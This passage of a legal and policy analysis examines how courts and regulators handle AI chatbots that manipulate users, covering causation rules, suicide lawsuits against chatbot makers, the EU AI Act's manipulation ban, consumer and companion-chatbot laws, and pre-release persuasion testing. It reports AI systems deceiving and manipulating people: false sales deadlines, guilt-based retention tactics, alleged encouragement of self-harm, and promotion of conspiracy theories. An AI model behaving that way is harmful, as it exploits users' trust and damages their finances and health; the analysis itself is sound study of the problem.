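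The 50% rule can be defended as more accurate than proportional liability, an argument Ben-Shahar attributes to the legal scholar David Kaye. If there is a 40% probability that a defendant caused a $100 harm, the defendant pays nothing under the 50% rule. That is $100 too little in 40% of cases, for an average error of $40. Under proportional liability the defendant pays $40 every time, which is $60 too little in 40% of cases and $40 too much in the other 60%, for an average error of $48. The 50% rule therefore misallocates less money on average. But if the aim is to prevent manipulation, the total a company expects to pay matters more, and under the 50% rule a company in this position expects to pay nothing.

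The 50% rule may also produce better evidence, because claimants who get nothing without proof have more reason to look for it. That argument is weak for chatbots, because the company holds most of the evidence. Ben-Shahar notes that a proportional rule gives the defendant more reason to produce evidence if the defendant holds it. However, proportional liability would bring more cases to court, and judges would have to settle an exact probability in each.

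Market-share liability is a proportional rule for cases where the claimant can't identify the manufacturer. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over injuries linked to DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had sold it, and the women couldn't tell whose product their mothers had used. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. This rule wouldn't help the savings customer, who knows which chatbot she used but not what she would have done without it. It might suit a pensioner who received messages a fraudster wrote with an unknown model. However, models differ in how readily they help fraudsters, whereas DES was much the same whoever made it.

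Some courts have allowed patients to claim for a lost chance of recovery. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late cancer diagnosis had cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. The patient would probably have died anyway, so the ordinary rule would have given the family nothing, but Washington's Supreme Court let the case proceed. Courts that accept this theory typically award the lost percentage of the full damages, here 14%.

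That subtraction works badly for rare injuries. In the example with 15 injuries per 100,000 users, the design lowered each person's chance of staying unharmed by only five in 100,000. For a $1 million injury, the award would be $50, compared with about $333,000 under proportional liability. Awards of $50 would add up to the harm the design caused only if all 100,000 users received one, injured or not. Some scholars have proposed making companies pay everyone they put at risk, before anyone is hurt, but few people would sue over $50. American courts have also mostly confined the theory to medical malpractice, where the doctor had taken on a duty to protect the patient's chances. The closest equivalent among AI systems is a chatbot sold as a therapist.

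A court can also shift the burden of proof to the defendant. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and one of them hit a man in the eye. The victim couldn't prove which, so the California Supreme Court made each hunter liable unless he could show that the shot wasn't his. This kind of rule helps victims most when evidence is missing, and does little for them when good statistics favour the company. If the relative risk is 1.5, there is a two-thirds chance that the company didn't cause the injury, so it can show that it probably didn't.

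Ben-Shahar describes a more selective proposal by Ariel Porat and Alex Stein, who would impose liability for uncertainty on whoever created it or could best have prevented it. A company that deleted its chat logs, or never compared customers who used its chatbot with those who didn't, would be an obvious candidate. But even a company that kept every log and ran a perfect trial couldn't identify the 48 buyers its chatbot had persuaded. Making it pay for that uncertainty would amount to ordinary proportional liability.

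### The European Union's presumptions

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) shifts burdens of proof. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules.

A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several provisions make this easier. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its chat logs. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Once she proves a defect, the court must presume that it caused her damage if that kind of damage is typically consistent with the defect. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively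 difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

These provisions would probably help a family whose child died after a chatbot failed to interrupt conversations about suicide, because self-harm is a typical result of that defect. They would help less where an AI system causes a subtle increase in a common problem. A one-third probability of causation hardly counts as "likely", and a company could use good statistics in rebuttal.

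The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. A user who develops depression could claim, but one who was merely frightened or misled could not. The directive also excludes purely financial loss, so the savings customer couldn't use it and would have to rely on her country's ordinary law of fault, contract or consumer protection.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims under national fault law, which can cover financial losses. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive would have given manipulation victims only limited help. A court could have presumed that a company's fault led to an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, but the claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage. The savings customer's difficulty is proving that the chatbot's advice led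 to the loss, since nobody would doubt that the instruction to favour the risky fund influenced that advice.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

The American chatbot cases that have received most attention are about deaths. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first of the suits against Character.AI described earlier, Megan Garcia alleged that the app's humanlike, personalised characters contributed to the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer. The court's opinion recounts a last exchange in which Setzer spoke of coming home to a character based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, and the character encouraged him, according to Rinkerman (2026), in *Is Your AI a “Guilty Party” in Civil and Criminal Cases?*

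In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the main claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. But she held that Garcia had adequately alleged causation for her failure-to-warn claim. Garcia argued that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known about its dangers. This argument avoids the problem of choice, because the court would have to consider what a mother would have done with a warning, which is easier to judge than what a troubled boy would have done without the app.

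Conway also treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its design rather than from the ideas or expressions within it, and allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. The claims never reached a jury. According to Rinkerman, a settlement was announced on January 7, 2026, and its terms are largely secret. A settlement does not establish causation, since a company may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win.

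*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, his parents' complaint alleges that the chatbot later encouraged him to harm himself and even gave him instructions. His parents argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

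OpenAI's defence mainly disputes causation. The company told the court that a full reading of the chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

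The history of suicidal thoughts is relevant to whether Raine would have died anyway. If the chatbot did make the difference, that history doesn't help OpenAI, because a defendant generally can't escape liability by showing that a less vulnerable person would have survived. The 100 referrals could help either side, because they suggest that the chatbot tried to steer Raine towards safety, but also that OpenAI's system had repeatedly detected the danger, which makes the death look more foreseeable.

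In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Raine's case is one of them. By December 1 there were 33 cases, and the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). As of a legal analysis published on Mondaq earlier in the year, the court in Raine's case had not resolved duty, defect or causation.

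In one of the newer cases, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that Habib's father counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions. The lawsuit dates the boy's suicidal thoughts to late March 2026, after the conversations had changed. If the evidence supports that sequence, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that his suicidal thoughts came first, though the sequence alone doesn't prove causation.

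Legal causation is harder to prove when the user harms someone else. The family of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and supplied information for the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In another suit, over a murder-suicide, a federal judge refused to pause proceedings while the California cases went ahead. The Daily Journal reports that the judge reasoned that a failure to warn depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

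### The social media verdict

A jury has decided causation in a closely related case. A 20-year-old woman, called K.G.M. in court papers, sued Meta and YouTube over harm from using Instagram and YouTube as a child. She said the apps had addicted her and worsened her mental health struggles, according to Fortune (2026). In March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent.

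On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, jurors found that both its negligence and its failure to warn were "a substantial factor in causing harm". They didn't have to find that the apps were the only or main cause of her problems. California's standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that is more than remote or trivial. It usually adds that conduct doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. Jurors therefore usually still apply a but-for test, but they can apply it to a worsening of existing problems and don't have to put a number on each influence.

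The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta paying 70%. That split divides responsibility between the two companies, whereas proportional liability in Shavell's sense would reduce the award to reflect the chance that neither company caused the harm. The plaintiff's lawyers told MLex that the jurors had divided ten to two, and a California civil verdict needs only nine votes.

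On June 9 Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. In the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*, the plaintiff's lawyers say the ruling confirmed that Instagram's design was a substantial factor. A judge reviewing a verdict in this way mainly checks whether the evidence could support it, which is weaker than agreeing with it. Meta and Google said they would appeal, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*.

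The verdict shows that a claim can succeed even though the person made their own choices over years and among many other influences. It is less useful as a guide to manipulation by chatbots, because the jury considered features that kept a child using an app. A fund company's customer who made one purchase has no comparable history of harm to show. The day before, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta under state law, according to Good Morning America (2026). That case depended on the company's conduct towards the public and didn't require proof of what had caused one child's illness.

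### What complete chat logs can prove

A chat log can show a court whether the user had mentioned the danger before the chatbot replied. Even someone who never used the chatbot may be able to get the log. A woman who said her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her sued OpenAI, and a judge gave the company about a week to hand over his logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

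Logs are most useful when people write down their reasons as they decide. If the savings customer had typed that she had planned to keep her money in cash but should move it if the fund was closing that night, she would have strong evidence of causation, much better than her memory a year later. Most customers press the button without explaining why.

Suppose the logs identify 12 of the 48 buyers whom the chatbot persuaded. The company then pays for a quarter of the harm, so the third factor of q is 0.25. The other 36 victims are among 536 buyers whose logs are inconclusive. They lose their cases because the probability that the chatbot persuaded any one of these buyers is only about 7%. With the earlier guesses for noticing and suing, q would be 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.025, half the figure in the original illustration.

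Complete logs can also help the company. People confide in chatbots about their illnesses, debts and family quarrels, and each of these is another possible cause of the harm. OpenAI's defence in Raine's case relies on the same record as the family's claim. Each side can quote the messages that favour it, but neither selection shows what the user would have done without the chatbot. The log also leaves out most of the user's life, including friends, school and other apps. Better records should make verdicts more accurate, though not always more favourable to victims.

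### Why severe cases reach court

Five of the eight cases in the motion to coordinate the OpenAI suits were about deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The people who died were 16 to 48 years old. The other coordinated cases allege serious injuries, such as delusions that ChatGPT reinforced.

After a death, as in the Character.AI cases, noticing the harm and finding a lawyer are rarely obstacles. Causation is also easier to prove because very few people die by suicide in any given month, so coincidence seems a poor explanation when a death closely follows weeks of disturbing conversations. By contrast, buying a risky fund is common, so a purchase that follows a sales pitch could easily be a coincidence.

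That reasoning can mislead a jury. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will die soon after a dark conversation even if no chatbot ever contributes to a death. People in despair are also more likely both to have such conversations and to die. A jury that sees only one case, chosen because its log is shocking, cannot tell how often similar conversations end harmlessly.

The selection also affects what companies learn from the courts. They can expect lawsuits over chatbots that encourage self-harm, and they have good reason to prevent them. They may settle the cases with the most damaging chat logs before a court rules on causation, so the published decisions may not reflect the strongest claims. But a company whose chatbot persuades one customer in twenty to buy a bad fund has little to fear from a 50% rule, even if its own sales data prove that the chatbot had this effect.

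## Legal rules triggered by harm and rules triggered by conduct

A law that banned the false deadline itself would avoid these problems of proof, because the savings company would break it even if the customer ignored the message. Speed limits work this way, because the police can fine a driver who hasn't hit anyone.

Donald Wittman's *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (1977) treats this as a choice about what to monitor. In road safety, speed is an input and accidents are the output. The choice between them depends largely on what each costs to observe, and an input is worth monitoring only if it predicts the output reasonably well. With manipulation, the output is a decision that someone would not otherwise have made, which hardly anyone can observe. The inputs are messages and instructions, which a company can store and an inspector can read. But they probably predict harm less well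 than speed predicts crashes, since Akbulut and colleagues found no reliable link between manipulative cues and changed minds.

### Prevention, penalties for acts and penalties for harm

*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies methods of enforcement by when the law intervenes, what sanction it uses and who starts the case. A later book chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003), describes three stages at which the state can intervene. It can prevent an act, for example by fencing off a reservoir or refusing to license a power plant. It can punish an act whether or not harm follows, for example by fining a hotel that has no sprinklers. It can also wait and punish only if harm occurs.

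With the savings app, a regulator could keep the chatbot off the market until it passed a test, fine the company for each false deadline, or leave customers to sue over their losses. The test and the fine are both safety regulation, but the regulator has to predict how the chatbot will behave in order to block its release, while fining the company for a false deadline takes only a copy of the message and proof that the fund stayed open after the deadline.

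According to Shavell, the less officials know about a danger compared with the people creating it, the later they should step in. A false deadline is an easy case, because a company has no honest reason to invent one. The remark about depending on her children is harder, because a good adviser might make it to a 40-year-old who is saving nothing for retirement. Regulators usually avoid judgments like this. Shavell observes that they require hotels to install sprinklers but rarely rule on how much wood a hotel may keep in its basement. A list of forbidden acts would therefore tend to cover lies and hidden sponsorship before it covered emotional pressure.

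Penalties for acts also work on companies with few assets. In Shavell's example, an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law punishes only harm, it deters the person only if they have assets of at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 offsets the benefit of 50. If the law always imposes a penalty of 100 for the act, assets of 50 are enough.

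That example assumes the state always catches the act. Suppose instead that the false deadline earns the savings company $100,000 in extra fees, and inspectors have a one-in-four chance of finding it. The fine must then be at least $400,000 to deter the company. If the company faced only one class action with a 5% chance of success, the damages would have to reach $2 million. A start-up with $500,000 could pay the fine but not the damages.

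The drawback of penalising conduct is that dangerous acts are far more common than injuries. Shavell guesses that penalising every act that could lead to an ordinary accident would multiply the number of cases by at least a thousand. In *The Scope of Punishment*, Garoupa and Obidzinski compare penalties for acts with penalties for harm, using a simple model in which offenders care only about the average penalty they expect. In this model, both kinds deter equally well, but penalties for acts punish more people. The drawback matters less for chatbots than for careless drivers, because a single instruction can produce thousands of manipulative messages, and a regulator can deal with all of them in one case.

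Who should bring the case depends on who can see the violation. Car-crash victims usually know who hit them, so letting them sue makes sense. Diners can't see into a restaurant's kitchen, so cities send inspectors. The savings customer is more like the diner, because she can read the message about the deadline but can't see the instruction behind it or the same message going to everyone else.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

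Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply.

The ban applies to placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, so a company can break the law before it has any customers. The ban binds both the provider that supplies the system and the deployer that uses it, each within its own responsibilities. Laboratory research is exempt, so a developer may build a manipulative chatbot to study it, but trials in real-world conditions are not exempt.

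The ban applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission interprets "purposefully" to include systems that picked up manipulative techniques in training without any human intending it, which addresses Noggle's example of the website algorithm. It excludes incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. The ban can also cover techniques that people notice but can't resist, so a chatbot that openly nags its users isn't automatically exempt.

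The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. That means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Authorities normally judge this by the average member of the group the system targets. If a chatbot tailors its messages so closely to each person that the average is little use, they may consider particular individuals instead.

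Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission tells authorities to consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be reversed, but says the effect on individuals must always be significant. The shopping assistant that overcharged 10 million people by $8 each, or $80 million in total, would therefore probably not meet this requirement.

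A "plausible causal link" must connect the technique to the distorted behaviour, and that behaviour to the harm. Plausible is a much lower standard than more likely than not, and no individual victim has to be identified. In the earlier illustration, the savings chatbot added 48 buyers per 1,000 customers, yet every buyer would lose a damages claim under the 50% rule. An authority enforcing Article 5 could still use the same sales figures as evidence against the company.

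### Why the ban still needs a forecast

The authority can act before anyone is injured, but it has to predict an injury. Suppose that a quarter of the 48 extra buyers would go on to lose money they couldn't afford to lose. That is 12 serious losses per 1,000 customers, or a 1.2% risk for each customer. Few people would call that "reasonably likely", but if the app has 100,000 customers, about 1,200 will suffer such a loss. Article 5 refers to harm to a person or a group of persons, which supports looking at the total. The guidelines give no percentage, so a company can't be sure how an authority will assess the risk.

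Authorities making this prediction are also supposed to ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. Courts ask a similar question in negligence cases. A company is not responsible for a user's depression if it was caused by events in the user's life that the company had no way of knowing about.

A fraudster who uses an AI system to imitate a grandson's voice and ask a pensioner for bail money clearly violates the AI Act's ban. The imitation is a deceptive technique, it leads the pensioner to send savings she wouldn't have sent to a stranger, and losing them is a significant harm. The Act exempts deployers from its duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes, but the European Commission doesn't let criminals rely on that exemption. Fraud is already a crime, though, and a fine has little effect on someone nobody can find, so the ban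 is more useful against a company that sells voice-imitation software without safeguards.

The savings app is a borderline case. The false deadline is clearly deceptive, and the company's instruction to favour the risky fund shows its purpose. Sales figures could establish that the chatbot changed decisions. Harm is harder to establish. If the fund could easily lose a third of its value, steering people into it when they need their money in two years is reasonably likely to hurt some of them badly. If the fund were only slightly riskier than cash, the likely cost might be a few hundred dollars in fees, and the ban probably wouldn't apply, even though the chatbot's conduct would be the same. So although Article 5 looks like a ban on conduct, whether the company broke it can depend on a financial forecast.

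If the company dropped the deadline and the remark about her children, disclosed that it earned more on the risky fund, and still recommended the fund with accurate reasons, its recommendation would be lawful persuasion under the guidelines, even though she might lose just as much money.

### Enforcement and amendment up to December 2026

National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to them, so a researcher or a competitor can report the chatbot even when its victims don't know they are victims. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the limit is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, far less than the $400,000 needed to deter the savings company in the example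 above. This lower cap spares small firms from ruin, but they are also the firms least able to pay damages.

Regulators have been slow to enforce the rules against manipulation. Denmark's digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, with telemarketing among the industries covered (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). These inspections may not have been about manipulating customers, because call centres can also break the Act's ban on software that reads workers' emotions. At EU level, attention was on a dispute involving OpenAI and Anthropic rather than on the treatment of consumers (Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)).

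McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that 38 more people were joining the European Commission's AI Office, and that the new rules they will enforce cover "harmful manipulation" as one of several systemic risks.

Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026. They left the manipulation ban in place and added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Unlike the manipulation ban, the new bans have no condition about significant harm. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the law if the system is intended to produce such material, or if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A tester can check whether the outcome is reproducible by asking the system for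 a forbidden image.

Lawmakers could write a similar rule for sales chatbots that foreseeably and repeatedly invent deadlines and have no adequate safeguard. An inspector could enforce it without knowing anything about the fund. The approach wouldn't extend easily to appeals to guilt or fear. An inspector can recognise a forbidden image by looking at it, but an appeal to guilt may be manipulative in one conversation and reasonable in another.

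### Consumer law's lower bar

EU consumer law already does some of this. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including trying to rush consumers by falsely stating that an offer will be available only for a very limited time. Under that rule, the savings company's deadline would be illegal whatever happened to the fund.

For practices that aren't on the list, the general test is whether they are likely to lead the average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission notes that authorities needn't prove that any consumer's behaviour changed, and that even accurate information can break the rule if its presentation misleads. The rule has no threshold of significant harm, so it covers the $8 overcharge. But it applies only to commerce, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that quietly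 takes sides in a referendum.

The main US equivalent is the Federal Trade Commission Act. Under the FTC's policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. A false deadline qualifies, and so does a hidden sponsorship that would matter to the buyer. For an investment app, the SEC would probably act instead, under its own rules against misleading clients, as it did against Schwab. But manipulation doesn't always involve misleading someone. A chatbot may wear down a lonely customer with affection and reproach without ever creating a false belief.

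The FTC could treat that kind of pressure as unfair, but unfairness is harder to prove. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to them or to competition. A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial, so the $8 overcharge could qualify here even though it probably falls outside Article 5. The main dispute would probably be over whether customers could reasonably have avoided the injury. A company would argue that they could have closed the app, and the FTC would have to show that the chatbot's pressure made that hard. This brings back some of the difficulty of proving that manipulation affected a choice.

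### Duties on companion chatbots

New York and California have passed laws aimed at chatbots that act as friends or partners. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Operators must also have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

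California's law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties are similar, with extra protection for users the operator knows to be minors, including break reminders every three hours. It differs most in letting individuals sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Mills (2026) observes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that people can therefore go to court without waiting for a regulator. But the claimant must have been injured by the violation, so private claims require harm even though the law regulates conduct. A user who just didn't get a reminder may struggle to show an injury.

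These duties resemble the sprinkler rule. Anyone who keeps a conversation going for three hours can see whether a reminder appears, and an inspector can type a suicidal message and check the response. The duties' effect on manipulation is much less certain. The voters who talked to Lin and colleagues' chatbots knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and many shifted their views anyway. A companion app can also remind a user that it is software and still send messages pleading with her to stay.

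*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that when users said goodbye to popular companion apps, roughly two-fifths of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints of something the user would miss. An early version of California's bill would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other methods of keeping people engaged, but legislators removed that requirement. The remaining duties are easier to check but address the manipulation less directly.

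The table applies each rule to four cases. It assumes that the savings app and the shopping assistant both mislead their users.

| Rule | False deadline for a risky fund | $8 overcharge for 10 million people | Chatbot secretly taking sides in a referendum | Companion using guilt to keep users talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | If serious losses are likely | Probably not | Doubtful, because the harm is to society more than to individuals | If serious psychological harm is likely |
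| EU consumer law | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly, if it affects a decision to pay |
| US deception | Yes | Yes | Only if the company misled users about its product | Only if it misleads them |
| US unfairness | Probably | Probably | Unlikely | If substantial injury is likely |
| New York and California companion laws | No | No | No | They require reminders but don't ban the guilt |

No row covers the referendum well, which is a problem because the case has no plaintiff either. The closest existing duty may be in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online services to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including risks to elections. ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under that law in August 2026, with a compliance deadline at the end of November, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). A risk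 assessment gives regulators something to review, but it is written by the company whose product is being assessed.

### The free-speech objection

Persuasion is one of the main things free speech protects, and a government that can decide how persuasive a chatbot may be has a dangerous power. It might judge chatbots manipulative when they argue against its policies.

American courts take this worry seriously. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of prescription records for tailoring drug sales pitches to individual doctors. The Court held that a state may not burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. A US law that capped a chatbot's efficacy, meaning its measured power to change minds, would have to overcome that precedent.

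Regulating AI persuasion before harm occurs raises a more serious free-speech problem than imposing liability afterwards. US courts presume that prior restraints, which are orders or licensing schemes that stop speech before it happens, are unconstitutional. Liability raises the problem too, because damages discourage speech, as the Supreme Court recognised when it limited libel suits in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). But a publisher facing damages can still publish and then defend itself, whereas a developer who needs a licence can't release anything until an official agrees.

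Chatbot users have free speech rights as listeners, even if a chatbot has no opinions to express and therefore no such rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it, because the law burdened the addressee's right to receive it. How far this reasoning protects chatbots is unsettled, and the judge in Garcia's case declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

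But listeners' rights don't always weigh against regulation. The savings customer has an interest in hearing the case for the risky fund, but not in being told a made-up deadline. The US Constitution doesn't protect false or misleading advertising, so rules against deceptive sales chatbots are likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

Disclosure rules are fairly safe as well. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have generally let governments require businesses to state plain, uncontroversial facts about their own services. "You are talking to an AI" and "we earn more if you choose this fund" both fit that description. A compulsory warning that a chatbot is manipulative probably doesn't, because the company could reasonably dispute it.

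Rules about design are harder to classify. A limit on unpredictable rewards regulates how an app works rather than what it says. A ban on chatbots making users feel guilty for saying goodbye also sounds like a design rule, but an inspector would have to read the chatbot's words to enforce it. Courts may then treat it as a restriction on content and demand a much stronger justification. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed a correlation with aggression but didn't prove that the games caused it. So a legislature that writes a conduct rule to avoid proving causation in each case may still have to prove it in general to defend the rule. Randomised trials of persuasion are better evidence of causation than California's studies were, at least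 for effects on purchases.

European law weighs free expression against other interests and requires restrictions on it to be proportionate. In the preamble to the July 2026 amendment, the European Union defends the new image bans as closely tailored, since they cover only realistic images of identifiable people and require only reasonable safeguards from general-purpose systems. The manipulation ban covers "manipulative techniques", a much vaguer category, but the requirement of significant harm narrows it considerably. That requirement makes the ban harder to enforce, but without it the ban would threaten a great deal of ordinary advertising and argument.

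Political persuasion has the strongest protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to treat even deliberate lies as unprotected merely because they are false. Elections are therefore hard to protect, because damages claims are least workable there and conduct rules are most open to challenge. Disclosure is the most promising option, because US courts have long accepted rules that make political advertisers identify themselves. Those rules could be extended to require companies to reveal when they have instructed their chatbots to favour one side.

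### The benefits of persuasive AI

Restricting persuasion would also deprive people of its benefits. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A fact-checker who reviewed 128 of the model's claims rated 99.2% of them true and none false.

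These people were probably better off, and a cap on efficacy would have stopped the chatbot for being effective. The same goes for a chatbot that talks someone into quitting smoking. In one of its examples, the European Commission places a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking outside Article 5, because it isn't likely to cause significant harm. Anyone who regards process harm as a wrong in itself would want the smoker to agree to those techniques first.

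But AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), some of the same researchers had GPT-4o discuss a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. The model was about as good at talking them into the theory as out of it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

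That favours rules about how a chatbot persuades over rules about how persuasive it is. Such rules would still miss arguments that mislead by omission, and outside commerce they would require officials to decide which political claims are true. These problems are smaller for a sales chatbot, since a regulator can check whether a fund really closes tonight. A rule against false claims would also barely restrict the debunking chatbot, whereas a limit on persuasiveness would restrict it as much as the chatbot spreading the conspiracy theory.

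## Measuring a model's power to manipulate before release

A rule on chatbot persuasion can apply before a model's release only if someone can find out how that model will persuade people. Testers can give the model a fixed list of prompts, have it talk to another model that plays a user, or have it talk to people. Fixed prompts are the cheapest method and trials with people the most expensive, but only trials with people measure whether anyone changes their mind.

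### Scripted prompts

In a scripted benchmark, every model receives the same prompts, and people or another model mark the replies. A tester of the savings app could write 300 questions from invented customers and count how many replies contained a false deadline. DarkBench, a benchmark that Akbulut and colleagues review, covers flattery, tactics for keeping users talking, and other manipulative design patterns. In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published RealityTest, which measures in five languages whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask.

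Developers can rerun a benchmark on every version of a model and compare the scores. Benchmarks can also include thousands of prompts on many subjects. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harms to democracy, and few of the replies were overtly harmful.

But a fixed prompt doesn't change in response to what the model says, so the tester never sees how the model responds when a customer hesitates. The test also involves no one to persuade, and Akbulut and colleagues point out that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view. A benchmark can therefore show that a model invents deadlines, but not that anyone would act on them.

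### Simulated users

A simulated user is a second model instructed to play a person. Akbulut and colleagues used four characters, who knew either a lot or a little about the subject and were either easy or hard to convince. Because no people were at risk, the researchers could make the tested model behave more aggressively than an ethics board would allow in a human trial. In a similar 2024 OpenAI test called MakeMePay, one model played a con artist and tried to get money from another.

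Tests with simulated users are useful only if those users react as people do. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies to simulated users contained a manipulative cue, compared with 30.3% of its replies to people. When the researchers gave the model a goal but didn't tell it to manipulate, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. The simulation correctly showed which instruction produced more manipulation, but its rates were more than double those with people.

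Models that simulate users are also poor at reproducing how people change their minds. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people in the UK gave their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. Six models then tried to reproduce each person's answers from a description of their background and personality. Five of the six showed no overall bias in either direction when given the person's real starting view, but all six failed when they had to guess it.

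The simulated people were too neutral, and they changed their minds more often than real people did but by smaller amounts. This can mislead a tester even when the average shift is right, because a few large shifts can produce the same average as many small ones, as in the savings example.

The models also couldn't rank the comments by how convincing people found them. That is a serious flaw in a safety test, because a tester comparing two versions of a sales chatbot wants to know which is more convincing. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) also reports that models and people judge single persuasive messages differently.

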